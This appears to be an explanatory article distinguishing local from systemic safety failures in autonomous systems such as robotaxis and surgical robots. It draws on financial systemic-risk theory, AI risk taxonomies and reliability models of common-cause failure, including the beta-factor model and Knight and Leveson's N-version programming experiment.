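# Local and systemic safety risks from autonomous systems

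## Autonomous systems and the ways they fail

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, carries out a task without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless taxis, bone-milling surgical robots, cardiac pacemakers and household thermostats. A local failure harms only the people near one or a few machines, while a systemic failure spreads across many machines or institutions and impairs something that a society relies on, such as ambulance services or hospital care. Researchers have not settled on a name for this distinction. It matters for policy because taking a dangerous product off the market, a familiar remedy, may correct a local failure but do little about a systemic one.

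### Two accidents, and one changed fact

In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then the robotaxi arm of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Koopman and Widen (2024) recount in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the software had lost track of where she was, and the car then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. This failure was local, in that it involved one car's error and injured one person.

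*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that cuts tumours out of kidneys under human supervision. So far it has operated only on hydrogel models, and in eight operations and 77 cuts it never cut into the tumour. A later version could plausibly make that error on a patient, quite possibly without anyone in the room noticing. Such errors often come to light only when the pathology results arrive hours or days later, and by then cancer cells may already have spread. Only that patient would face further treatment and a worse outlook.

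If the same software runs in every car in the city and every hospital in the country, no single machine is any worse than before, but every car will make the same mistake about a person under its chassis whenever the circumstances recur. Cruise had met this problem earlier that year, when one of its taxis ran into the back of an articulated bus because the software was tracking the front half and ignoring the rear. Its other cars had the same code, and Cruise recalled about 300 cars after that single collision, according to Auto.ru's *Женщина попала под колёса роботакси Cruise по вине водителя-человека*, a Russian report on the later pedestrian accident.

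In the hospitals, most of the harm comes from the delay in discovering the error. If 200 hospitals each perform one such operation a day and pathology takes three days, about 600 patients will have had surgery before the first bad result comes back.

### Who can stop the machine

In *The Future of Legal and Ethical Regulations for Autonomous Robotics* (2018), Xu and Borson note that there is no universal definition of an autonomous system. They define one very broadly, as a system that makes choices by rules fixed in advance, without a person intervening at the moment of choice, so a traffic light that responds to pressure sensors qualifies. They conclude that autonomy is not fundamentally new and that each device belongs under the existing rules of its own field. How far harm can spread depends less on whether a system is called autonomous than on whether a person can stop it.

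*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sorts systems in this way. It is about weapons, but its scheme applies equally well to cars and surgical robots. In semi-autonomous operation, with a human "in the loop", the machine performs an action, then waits for a person to approve the next one. Such a machine isn't strictly autonomous by the definition above, but it marks one end of the scale. In supervised operation, with a human "on the loop", the machine carries on unless someone halts it. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time. The same device can move between these forms. A thermostat, for example, is fully autonomous while its owner is away, but supervised once the owner can watch and adjust it from a phone.

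Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the supervisor needs time to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act. Scharre gives the example of a steering wheel in a self-driving car. The wheel is a real safeguard in a slow car with an attentive person behind it, but it provides only an illusion of control at highway speed in dense traffic when the person's mind is elsewhere. He therefore looks at damage potential, the harm that a failing system can do before someone is able to stop it. This depends on how dangerous the task is where the machine performs it and how long the correction takes. A person in the loop may not prevent the first error but can prevent later ones.

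Robotaxis do not fit neatly into one category. The passenger has no controls to take over. Remote staff can help a stuck car, so the car is in a sense supervised over a span of minutes, but not in the half-second before a collision. Koopman and Widen add that a company that wants to run many such cars has to keep remote intervention to a minimum.

### Where surgical robots stand in 2026

Most surgical robots in use have little autonomy because a surgeon steers them. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots among the devices that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 42 work under the surgeon's continuous control. Four can run preprogrammed actions for a particular task, and the three most autonomous can also draw up a plan for the individual patient. One of those three, the TSolution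 One, mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches. These figures count robot models, so they do not show how many patients each kind of robot treats.

In August 2026, most robotic surgery was still remote manipulation, with the surgeon controlling the whole operation, according to Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) in *Surgery 4.0*. They also list several exceptions. Lasers reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters, radiosurgery machines deliver a planned dose to a target in the brain, and a pacemaker senses and acts for years with no clinician involved. Gumbs and colleagues place bone-milling robots at level 4 on their scale of autonomy and Lee and colleagues place them at level 3, although the robots do the same thing in both papers.

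Soft tissue is harder, since it moves and deforms as the robot cuts. MedicalBrief reported that a robot completed one step of a gallbladder removal without human intervention, on eight organs outside the body. In October 2025 a surgeon performed the first ten robotic cataract operations on people. According to Guttman Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, the surgeon controlled the robot throughout five of them and only supervised it for parts of the other five. The surgeon himself reported that the results were excellent. Participants in the workshop behind the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) expect autonomy to arrive task by task, starting where the anatomy is geometrically predictable. The kidney operation described above is therefore not yet possible, though it may be fairly soon, whereas the car accident could happen today.

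### Fault, failure, hazard, harm, risk

Safety engineers distinguish five terms that people often use interchangeably. A fault is an abnormal condition inside a system, such as a dead sensor or a defect in its code. A failure is behaviour that departs from what the system's operators intended. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury to people or damage to things they value. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the bus collision, the fault was in the tracking software, the hazard was a car closing on an obstacle that its software ignored, and the failure was that the car drove into it.

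There is disagreement about how broadly to define harm. ISO 26262, a leading international standard for road vehicle safety, defines it as physical injury to persons and covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment. Koopman and Widen would add burdens on society at large. Their main example is a robotaxi that stops in its lane because it has met a situation it cannot handle. The designers intended the stop and nobody is hurt, so under ISO 26262 there is neither a hazard nor harm, even if the car is blocking a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work by August 2023, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. None definitively led to an injury. The ISO definition still seems inadequate here, because delaying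 a fire engine is dangerous even when nobody is hurt as a result.

Harm can also occur when the parties disagree about whether the system failed. On 23 January 2026 a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the company's account in Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used its own model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Police reported no injuries, but Waymo later told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, that the child had suffered minor ones, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). NHTSA opened a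 preliminary evaluation (NHTSA, 2026). If Waymo is right, the car worked as intended and a child was still hurt. A critic could answer that a careful driver goes slower past a school at drop-off time, so the car was already going too fast before it braked.

### Unit, fleet and class

Safety can be measured at three levels. A unit is one machine. A fleet is all the machines that one operator runs on the same software. A class is all systems of a kind, such as robotaxis or bone-milling robots, regardless of who makes them.

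Most published safety figures are averages per unit, such as injuries per million miles. These averages cannot settle whether a fleet is safe, because they do not show whether failures happen at the same time. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, for example, each car might break down, on average, one day in a thousand. If the breakdowns are unrelated, about one car stops on a typical day, and the chance that ten or more stop on the same day is roughly one in nine million. If the breakdowns all come from a shared fault that stops every car together, the average per car is the same, but the entire fleet stops about once every three years. Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes.

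Scharre argues that because a software flaw in one system probably exists in all identical systems, an operator should add up the damage that every unit running at the same time could do. Current practice in the car industry does not require this. Koopman and Widen describe how engineers identify hazards, reduce the risk of each one to a reasonable level, and then treat the vehicle as safe, with no explicit requirement to examine how separate hazards relate. Koopman and Widen would redefine risk to cover patterns of losses, including losses that occur together. They had in mind cases such as the line of robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco in 2023, reportedly because a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile network.

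Autonomous vehicles can collectively cause harm even if every fleet performs well. Koopman and Widen point out that mass transit is far safer than driving. If robotaxis were as safe as human drivers but drew passengers off trains and buses, total deaths could rise, and the increase would not be visible in any operator's crash statistics. Lost fares could then weaken the transit system.

### Withdrawal, and who does the withdrawing

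Market withdrawal is the removal of a product from sale or use. A recall is the repair, update or return of products already in use, and it need not remove them from use. After the bus collision, Cruise recalled its 300 cars by updating their software remotely. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Xu and Borson stress that the party that is legally liable may not bear the cost in the end, because insurance spreads it and manufacturers pass it on in higher prices. An externality is a cost that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product, such as the woman under the Cruise taxi.

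Buyers, makers and regulators can each cause a product to be withdrawn, but they act on different information and for different reasons. Buyers stop buying a product when they learn of a danger and care enough about it to go elsewhere. The buyer is not always the person at risk. When a hospital buys a surgical robot, for example, the patient bears the physical risk. A maker can pull or update a product faster than anyone else and usually knows the most about the fault, but it weighs the cost of acting against the liability and lost trust it expects from waiting. A regulator can overrule both if it has the legal power and the evidence. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or defect that it can tie to a pattern of losses, and has not historically judged a vehicle by its overall balance of risk.

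Regulators also step in at different stages for different products. Xu and Borson note that American consumer electronics generally go on sale without approval and come off the market if they prove unsafe, whereas carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards and many medical devices need a regulator's approval before sale.

A manufacturer's attempts to fix a fault can fail. Waymo's cars in Austin kept illegally passing school buses after several attempts to correct the behaviour, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo driverless vehicles continues following latest collision with student*. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta.

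## What separates a local failure from a systemic one

Each time one of Waymo's cars illegally passed a school bus, it endangered only the children around that bus. Whether repeating such a failure makes it systemic depends on what "systemic" means. The debate over that definition is oldest in finance, where it concerns banks.

### The definition from finance

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The sign of systemic risk is correlation, where most of the parts get into trouble together. A single bank failing because its managers lent badly is a local failure, while banks failing in clusters across a country is a systemic one.

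Kaufman and Scott found that economists use the term "systemic risk" for three different processes. A macroshock is one large event that hits most of the economy at nearly the same time. In a chain reaction, Bank A defaults on a payment to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, B then defaults on Bank C, and so on, even if only Bank A suffered the original loss. In a common shock, one bank fails and depositors look for other banks with similar loans. They pull their money out before anyone has worked out which banks are in trouble, so sound banks also lose deposits, at least for a while.

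Kaufman and Scott found little evidence that failures spread among American banks in a chain reaction. When Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. Congressional staff later calculated what would have happened if those banks had lost 60 cents of every dollar, more than ten times the estimated loss. Only 27 would have become insolvent, and none would have if the loss had been ten cents. Trouble did spread between banks, but almost entirely to those with the same kinds of loans. These findings predate the crisis of 2008, and the Continental figures are hypothetical, since a federal agency protected every creditor. They are still a good reason to ask what the parts of a system have in common, as well as how they connect.

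Six years after Kaufman and Scott defined systemic risk, Taylor wrote in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* that the term was still "vague and amorphous". In 2009 the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies proposed a different test, which *The Reduction of Systemic Risk in the United States Financial System* quotes. Under this test, a risk is systemic if trouble in all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services and could seriously damage the rest of the economy. The number of failed banks is not decisive, and one might be enough if payments stopped. In a systemic failure of machines, many parts fail together, as in Kaufman and Scott's definition, and people lose a service they need, as in the 2009 test.

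### Four criteria and four levels

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) extend the idea of systemic risk from finance to AI. They draw four criteria from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first is scale and scope, meaning the harm reaches a large part of a system. The second is collective harm, meaning society loses more than the sum of individual losses, as when courts can no longer trust evidence. The third is that the harm may be irreversible. The fourth is complexity, meaning the parts interact, so harm spreads in ways that are hard to predict or contain.

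The irreversibility criterion is more useful when applied to the system than to individual victims. Every death is irreversible, so a single fatal crash would meet the criterion if it applied to victims. For the system, the test is whether the hospital service or the public's trust can return to what it was.

Hacker and colleagues apply their four criteria to false statements by chatbots. A wrong birthday is a local error. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man to child murder, which seriously harmed him, but they would still call this local if such cases stay exceptional. False statements become a systemic problem when there are so many that people stop trusting their sources of information, and correcting individual falsehoods no longer repairs the damage. They do not say how many false statements this takes, or how many of the four criteria a case must meet to count as systemic.

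They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise. At the single-model level, hundreds of products depend on one AI model, so a bias in it distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. At the multi-model level, institutions use different models trained on similar data, and the models make the same mistakes at once. For example, traders' models might all sell simultaneously. At the level of model and platform, a large online service spreads what a model produces. Their example is Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X. At the level of model and institution, a public body or a bank builds a model into its decisions. A police force that sends patrols where a biased model predicts crime can entrench that bias in the justice system.

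Hacker and colleagues wrote about software, but the levels also apply reasonably well to machines. A robotaxi fleet that runs one program belongs at the single-model level. If rival companies' cars all misread the same unusual road sign because their training data lacked it, that is a multi-model failure. A hospital that has reorganised its operating theatres around one robot has a problem at the level of model and institution. The level helps show who could fix the problem, since a company can patch its own program but can't on its own fix a weakness it shares with competitors.

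### Three routes from local to systemic

A local failure can become systemic through a common cause, through a cascade, or through the slow accumulation of small harms.

In a common-cause failure, many units fail together because they share a fault, a supplier or a condition they cannot handle. No unit has to affect any other. For example, any car in the Cruise fleet could have made the tracking error that caused one of them to hit a bus.

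The common shock in banking also involves a human decision. Suppose, similarly, that a surgical robot injures a patient, and managers at other hospitals suspend their own robots as a precaution because they don't know whether those robots have the same fault. Each manager may be right to do so, but patients across the country lose access to the operation in the same week, even at hospitals whose robots were sound.

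In a cascade, a failure in one part of a system causes failures in other parts. Slack stops a cascade. Kaufman and Scott point out that a loss passes along a chain of banks only if it exceeds the capital of each bank it reaches, so one well-capitalised bank can end the chain. Ambulance services have a similar buffer. Suppose a city needs 40 ambulances on duty and has 45. If stalled robotaxis hold up five, the other 40 are enough. If they hold up ten, some emergency calls wait, and the remaining crews travel further and stay out longer, so later calls wait as well.

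A cascade can start without any part malfunctioning. In the 2010 "flash crash", stock-trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes (Critch and Russell, 2023, *TASRA*). *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) says each program was working as intended and attributes the crash partly to the interactions between them. People later reversed the damage, but Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, observes that programs like these trade too fast for a person to step in, and that mistakes in other industries may be harder to undo than a stock trade.

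The speed at which a failure spreads determines when protection has to be in place. Kaufman and Scott note that in most industries trouble spreads slowly enough for firms to protect themselves after the first shock, whereas banks need their capital beforehand. Software that controls a thousand vehicles is closer to a bank in this respect.

Harm that accumulates has no single moment of failure. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. The amount in any one meal is too small to notice, but over years it damages people's mental health, and if enough people are affected, the institutions that depend on them can break down. Regulators now test food to prevent this. Koopman and Widen worry that robotaxis will draw passengers off trains and buses. This harm would also accumulate, since no single ride measurably harms the transit system.

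Accumulation fits badly with Kaufman and Scott's definition, because their warning sign is parts failing together, and in accumulation nothing fails on any particular day. The 2009 test fits better, because under it many small harms become systemic once they impair a service that people depend on, even if nobody can say when that happened. In practice, the lack of a clear date makes accumulation the hardest route to detect and probably the easiest for a company to deny.

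### Harm without a responsible maker

Critch and Russell classify large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They start by asking whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily responsible for the technology. If there is none, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. If there is one, they ask what it expected and intended, which yields five more types:

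- Type 2: the makers did not expect a major effect on society.
- Type 3: they expected a major effect but no substantial risk, and the result was worse than they expected.
- Type 4: they anticipated the harm and went ahead for profit or influence.
- Type 5: criminals or other non-state groups meant to cause harm.
- Type 6: a state used the technology as a weapon or for law enforcement.

"TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" gives the flash crash as a real example of its Type 1 risk, diffusion of responsibility. It also gives a fictional one, in which scientists release a free program that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them turn to theft. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and the new arrests feed its predictions,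 reinforcing the cycle. Courts try to ban the program but struggle because it relies on public and purchasable information. Although the scientists built the program, the harm comes from the combined effects of employers and police using it.

Robotaxis could produce a Type 1 harm too. Suppose three companies operate in a city and a main road closes. Each company's software finds the best detour, all three send their cars down the same narrow street, and the street jams. An investigator would find nothing wrong with any one of the cars. If a fleet stalls because of its own operator's software, the failure would probably be Type 3, since there is a company to hold responsible.

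Who is responsible for a failure is a separate question from how far it spreads. A single company can cause a systemic failure, but one can also occur when every company has behaved reasonably. Having no responsible maker matters most for remedies, because a regulator then has no single product to withdraw.

### Ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Several neighbouring terms sound alike, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

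In finance, systematic risk is the part of an investment's risk that comes from the market as a whole, which an investor cannot remove by buying many different shares. A recession that lowers all share prices is an example, even if every bank stays open. The term is easily confused with "systemic risk", and Kaufman and Scott's article on systemic risk has the running head "What is Systematic Risk?"

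The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the idea of the system accident, or "normal accident", in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that when a system is complex and its parts are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one quickly affects the next, several small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw, even if the system is well managed. Perrow's idea explains how an accident happens, which doesn't determine how far the harm spreads. A surgical robot could injure one patient through an unexpected interaction between its camera, its software and a nurse's adjustment, which would be both a system accident and a local failure. One wrong line of code could stop a whole fleet without any complex interaction. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish "system failures" in Perrow's sense from "systemic risks".

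The idea of structural risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They object to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because a technology can also do harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions. They cite a prominent and still debated account of the First World War, in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On that account, the railways worked as intended and still made war more likely. They compare studying structural risk to studying an avalanche by asking why the slope became so steep, rather than what set it off.

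A local failure, such as a single car crash, can have structural causes, such as pressure on the engineers. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that structural risk will have vague boundaries as a category if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important.

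A risk is catastrophic if it could do a great deal of harm. A dam burst that drowns a village is a catastrophe for that village, even if every other dam holds and the country still has water and power. A systemic failure may do less harm than this.

Scherer uses the word "local" in another sense. Local control is lost when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and general control is lost when no human can. If a hacker takes over a robotaxi, its operator has lost local control, but general control remains because the hacker is steering. The hacker might endanger one passenger or, with access to the whole fleet, shut down a city's streets. Scherer's distinction is therefore about who can still stop the machine, which affects how much damage it could do but does not determine how many people it will harm.

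### Four hard cases

Some cases meet one criterion clearly and fail another. The table applies the four criteria of Hacker and colleagues to four of them.

| Case | Reaches a large part of a system | Harm beyond the sum of individual harms | Hard for the system to reverse | Spreads through interacting parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bus crash kills fifty people | No | Usually not | No | No | Local |
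| Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people in a year | Yes, in total | Partly | No | Very little | Many local failures |
| One faulty robot harms many patients in one hospital | Only within that hospital | Only if others lose access to care | Usually not | No | Local |
| A fleet blocks a city and injures nobody | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Systemic |

Whether harm spreads depends on the surroundings as much as on the vehicle. A bus crash can badly injure fifty people without making other buses crash. It could still have wider effects in a small town, where the injured would overwhelm the only hospital and other emergencies would have to wait. If the same crash happened near a large city, the hospitals would still be able to handle other emergencies.

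Deaths from human driving are the hardest case to classify. Human driving kills tens of thousands of people each year in the United States alone, far more than any robotaxi failure has. These deaths are mostly independent of one another, since a drunk driver in Ohio does not make a tired driver in Texas more likely to crash, although a sheet of black ice can cause a pile-up. They are a very large number of separate breakdowns under Kaufman and Scott's definition. But Critch and Russell count harms to individuals from AI as societal in scale once those harms are "sufficiently widespread", and they would count driving deaths the same way if they applied that rule to driving.

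A large number of separate crashes could reasonably be called either local or systemic, but "local" is more useful here, provided that nobody takes it to mean "unimportant". If crashes are independent, a measure that prevents one in ten of them prevents about one in ten deaths. It works on each car and driver separately and does not need to address what happens when a large share of cars fail together. The total number of deaths is still a reason to act, and may well be a stronger one than the risk of a blocked city.

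The injuries from the faulty surgical robot are correlated because the same fault causes each one, but the harm stays in one hospital and ends when staff stop using the machine. Anyone judging whether this failure is systemic has to say which system they mean. The hospital's kidney department has lost its whole service, while the country's health care system has lost one machine. If no other hospital in the region offers the operation, patients elsewhere lose access to it too, and the failure is more systemic.

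The blocked city is the clearest systemic failure of the four, because many vehicles fail together and nobody in the city, including ambulance crews, can use the roads. Unlike the driving deaths, it is reversible, since there are no injuries to count and the streets may be clear again within hours. The flash crash was also reversible, so irreversibility cannot be a requirement for a systemic failure, although it makes one worse.

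### A difference of degree, with thresholds

The cases suggest that local and systemic failures differ in degree. A fault can affect one car, a tenth of the fleet or all of it. Failures can be weakly or strongly correlated. The disruption can close one street for an hour or a whole city centre for a day. None of these scales has an obvious point at which a failure becomes systemic.

Buffers are the best argument for treating local and systemic failures as different in kind. A city with five spare ambulances can absorb five delays, but its ambulance service begins to fail at the sixth. A bank can survive losing slightly less than its capital, but may bring down its creditors if it loses slightly more. A small increase in the number of faults can therefore suddenly change the kind of harm. However, the threshold depends on how much slack the city or the hospital has, so a budget cut can move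 it without any change to the machines.

The same product can therefore pose a local risk in one setting and a systemic risk in another. Ten robotaxis in a large city can hardly cause a systemic failure by stalling, but several thousand of the same model could, especially if residents have given up their own cars and the bus service has shrunk. A product's sophistication doesn't determine which risk it poses either. Hacker and colleagues criticise EU law for tying systemic risk to the most advanced AI models, when simpler ones can also cause widespread harm.

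### Rules for products and rules for systems

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was "focused on individual harms", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The bill took a product-safety approach, as the EU had, and asked companies to check whether their own products could cause such harm. Her concern was what happens to financial markets, the economy, regulation and politics when autonomous systems carry out a large share of the activity in them. She cited automated trading, which already existed, and AI agents that she said would soon buy, sell and run websites. She wanted every regulator to study how such systems would affect its own field, including whether markets would stay liquid and competitive and whether people could still trust the courts.

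Schwarcz (2018) makes a similar complaint about financial regulation in *Systematic Regulation of Systemic Risk*, arguing that the rules written after the 2008 crisis are "unduly entity-based" because they focus on individual firms and largely ignore markets and other critical parts of the financial system. If that is right, even regulators in the field with the longest experience of systemic risk have found it easier to regulate individual firms than the whole system.

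Hadfield's criticism is weaker for common-cause failures than for cascades and accumulated harms. A product-safety rule can deal with many common-cause failures, because a regulator who finds a design defect in one copy has found it in all of them. Cascades and accumulated harms are harder to catch this way. A robotaxi that stops when it cannot interpret a situation may pass every single-vehicle test, but those tests don't show how a city's traffic is affected when several hundred robotaxis stop on the same afternoon.

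## How a shared fault turns one failure into many

If several hundred robotaxis stop on the same afternoon, the cause is almost certainly something they have in common, such as a line of code, a map or a phone network. Human drivers have less in common. They learned to drive separately, slept for different lengths of time and are looking at different things, so one driver's mistake does little to help predict whether the driver in the next street will make one.

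Human drivers react differently to the same problem, even though fog or ice can raise the risk for all of them at once. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, some drivers go at once, some hesitate and a few refuse, but most of the traffic keeps moving. Cars running the same software version will usually make the same decision when their sensors give them the same picture, so a situation that makes one car stop and wait for help can stop every car that encounters it.

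### Measuring how far failures go together

Let p be the chance that a car fails on a given day, and let r be the correlation between failures in any two cars. If one car fails, the chance that any other car fails on the same day is p + r(1 − p). When r is 0, that chance is still p. When r is 1, it is 1, so either all the cars fail or none do.

In a fleet of N cars, the average number of failures per day is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number swings around that average, does depend on it:

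Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part outside the square brackets is the variance for N unrelated cars. The rest comes from adding up the correlation over every pair of cars. Each car is paired with N − 1 others, so the correlation matters more as the fleet grows.

In the earlier example of a fleet of 1,000 cars, each with a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, the variance in the number of daily failures is 0.999 if the cars fail independently and 999 if they all fail together. The chance of ten or more failures on one day is about 1 in 9 million in the first case and 1 in 1,000 in the second.

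Even tiny correlations matter in a fleet this large. An r of 0.001 doubles the variance, and an r of 0.01 makes it eleven times as large. In a pilot with ten cars, an r of 0.01 would raise the variance by only 9 per cent, too little to notice. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether the cars in a large fleet will fail together.

Variance matters only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. If 1,000 stalled cars do exactly 1,000 times the harm of one, expected harm is the same in both fleets. If harm instead grows with the square of the number, ten cars failing together do 100 times the harm of one. Expected harm is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its average, which is about 2 for the independent fleet and 1,000 for the fleet that fails together. The square is only an assumption, and in a real city harm probably stays near zero for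 the first few stalled cars, then rises quickly, and levels off once every main road is blocked.

### The same correlation, two different fleets

The correlation between failures doesn't determine how often many cars fail on the same day. Two fleets of 1,000 cars can both average one failure a day, with a correlation of about 0.01 and expected squared harm of 11 or 12, and still have such days at quite different rates.

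In one fleet, cars fail independently, except that an event stops all of them at once about every 100,000 days, or 274 years, on average. In the other, nine out of ten software versions work perfectly, and the tenth has a bug that gives each car a 1 in 100 chance of failing each day. The chance of ten or more failures on a random day is about 1 in 100,000 in the first fleet and 1 in 18 in the second. The second fleet's operator would notice the problem within a day or two of installing the bad version, while the first fleet's operator would most likely never see the event and would have no warning if it came.

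The two fleets differ in what triggers the fault. In the first, a single event triggers it in every car at the same moment, such as a power cut, a lost network connection, a bad update or a date the software cannot handle. In the second, every car has the bug but encounters it separately. For example, the tracking error that sent a Cruise taxi into the back of a bus could affect a car only when it was behind an articulated bus. A shared fault causes simultaneous failures only when the trigger is also shared, as it was when robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco in 2025 and in Wuhan in 2026.

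### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis, because a backup is useless if it fails along with the thing it backs up. Their most common tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, it splits a unit's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

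The first part covers failures of one unit alone, and the second covers failures of all the units together. β is the share of a unit's failures that are of the second kind. When failures are rare, β nearly equals the correlation r.

The table applies the model to the 1,000 cars. Every row has the same risk per car, and so the same average of one failure a day.

| Shared part of the failure rate (β) | Cars failing on their own per day | Whole fleet stops, on average | Chance of ten or more failures on a given day | Expected harm, if it grows with the square |
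|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | Never | 1 in 9 million | 2 |
| 1% | 0.99 | Once in 274 years | 1 in 100,000 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.9 | Once in 27 years | 1 in 10,000 | 102 |
| 100% | 0 | Once in 2.7 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a β of 10 per cent, about 98 per cent of the expected harm comes from a day that occurs once in 27 years. An operator could publish excellent safety figures for two decades with no data on such a day. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argue more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

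The model also shows the limits of backups inside a single machine. Suppose a car's braking computer can fail without anyone noticing until the next inspection, and is out of action 1 per cent of the time on average. With a second, independent computer, both would be out of action about 0.013 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of the failures are shared, that figure rises to about 0.11 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures, which a third computer wouldn't reduce.

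Engineers can't measure β directly by examining a machine. They sometimes estimate it from records of past failures, but they often rely on judgement or a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions about matters such as physical separation, training and the variety of components. The answers give a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the unit that makes the decisions, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for the parts that carry the decisions out. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. The ranges are also for backups designed to be separate, so β could well be higher for cars that all run one program and were not designed that way.

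In the beta-factor model, a shared failure always takes out every unit, which is too pessimistic for most fleets. For example, an overloaded phone network in one district stops only the cars in that district. Rausand and Lundteigen also describe the binomial failure rate model, from 1977, in which shocks arrive at random and each shock disables each unit with a fixed probability. If a shock stops a fifth of the cars, and the shared part of each car's risk is still 10 per cent, shocks come about once in five and a half years and stop around 200 cars each time. Expected squared harm falls from 102 to about 22, but a city should now expect to see a day with 200 stranded cars.

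Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several units to that cause. In the Cruise case, the root cause was an error in the tracking code, and the coupling factor was that every car ran that code. Their list of coupling factors also includes shared maintenance staff, procedures and location. Removing root causes prevents both single and shared failures, but removing a coupling factor may leave each car as likely to fail as before, and its benefit would not show up in injuries per million miles.

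### Whether separate development gives independent failures

If the problem is that every car runs the same program, an obvious solution is to have different people write different programs. Software engineers call this N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail once in 1,000 cases would both fail only once in a million.

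In the 1980s engineers were already relying on the assumption that separately written programs would make independent errors. The Airbus A310 had two such programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. But nobody had properly tested the assumption. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported an experiment designed to test it.

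Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of the same program in Pascal. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile, based on 15 mostly geometrical conditions. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had checked thoroughly.

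Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same input in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

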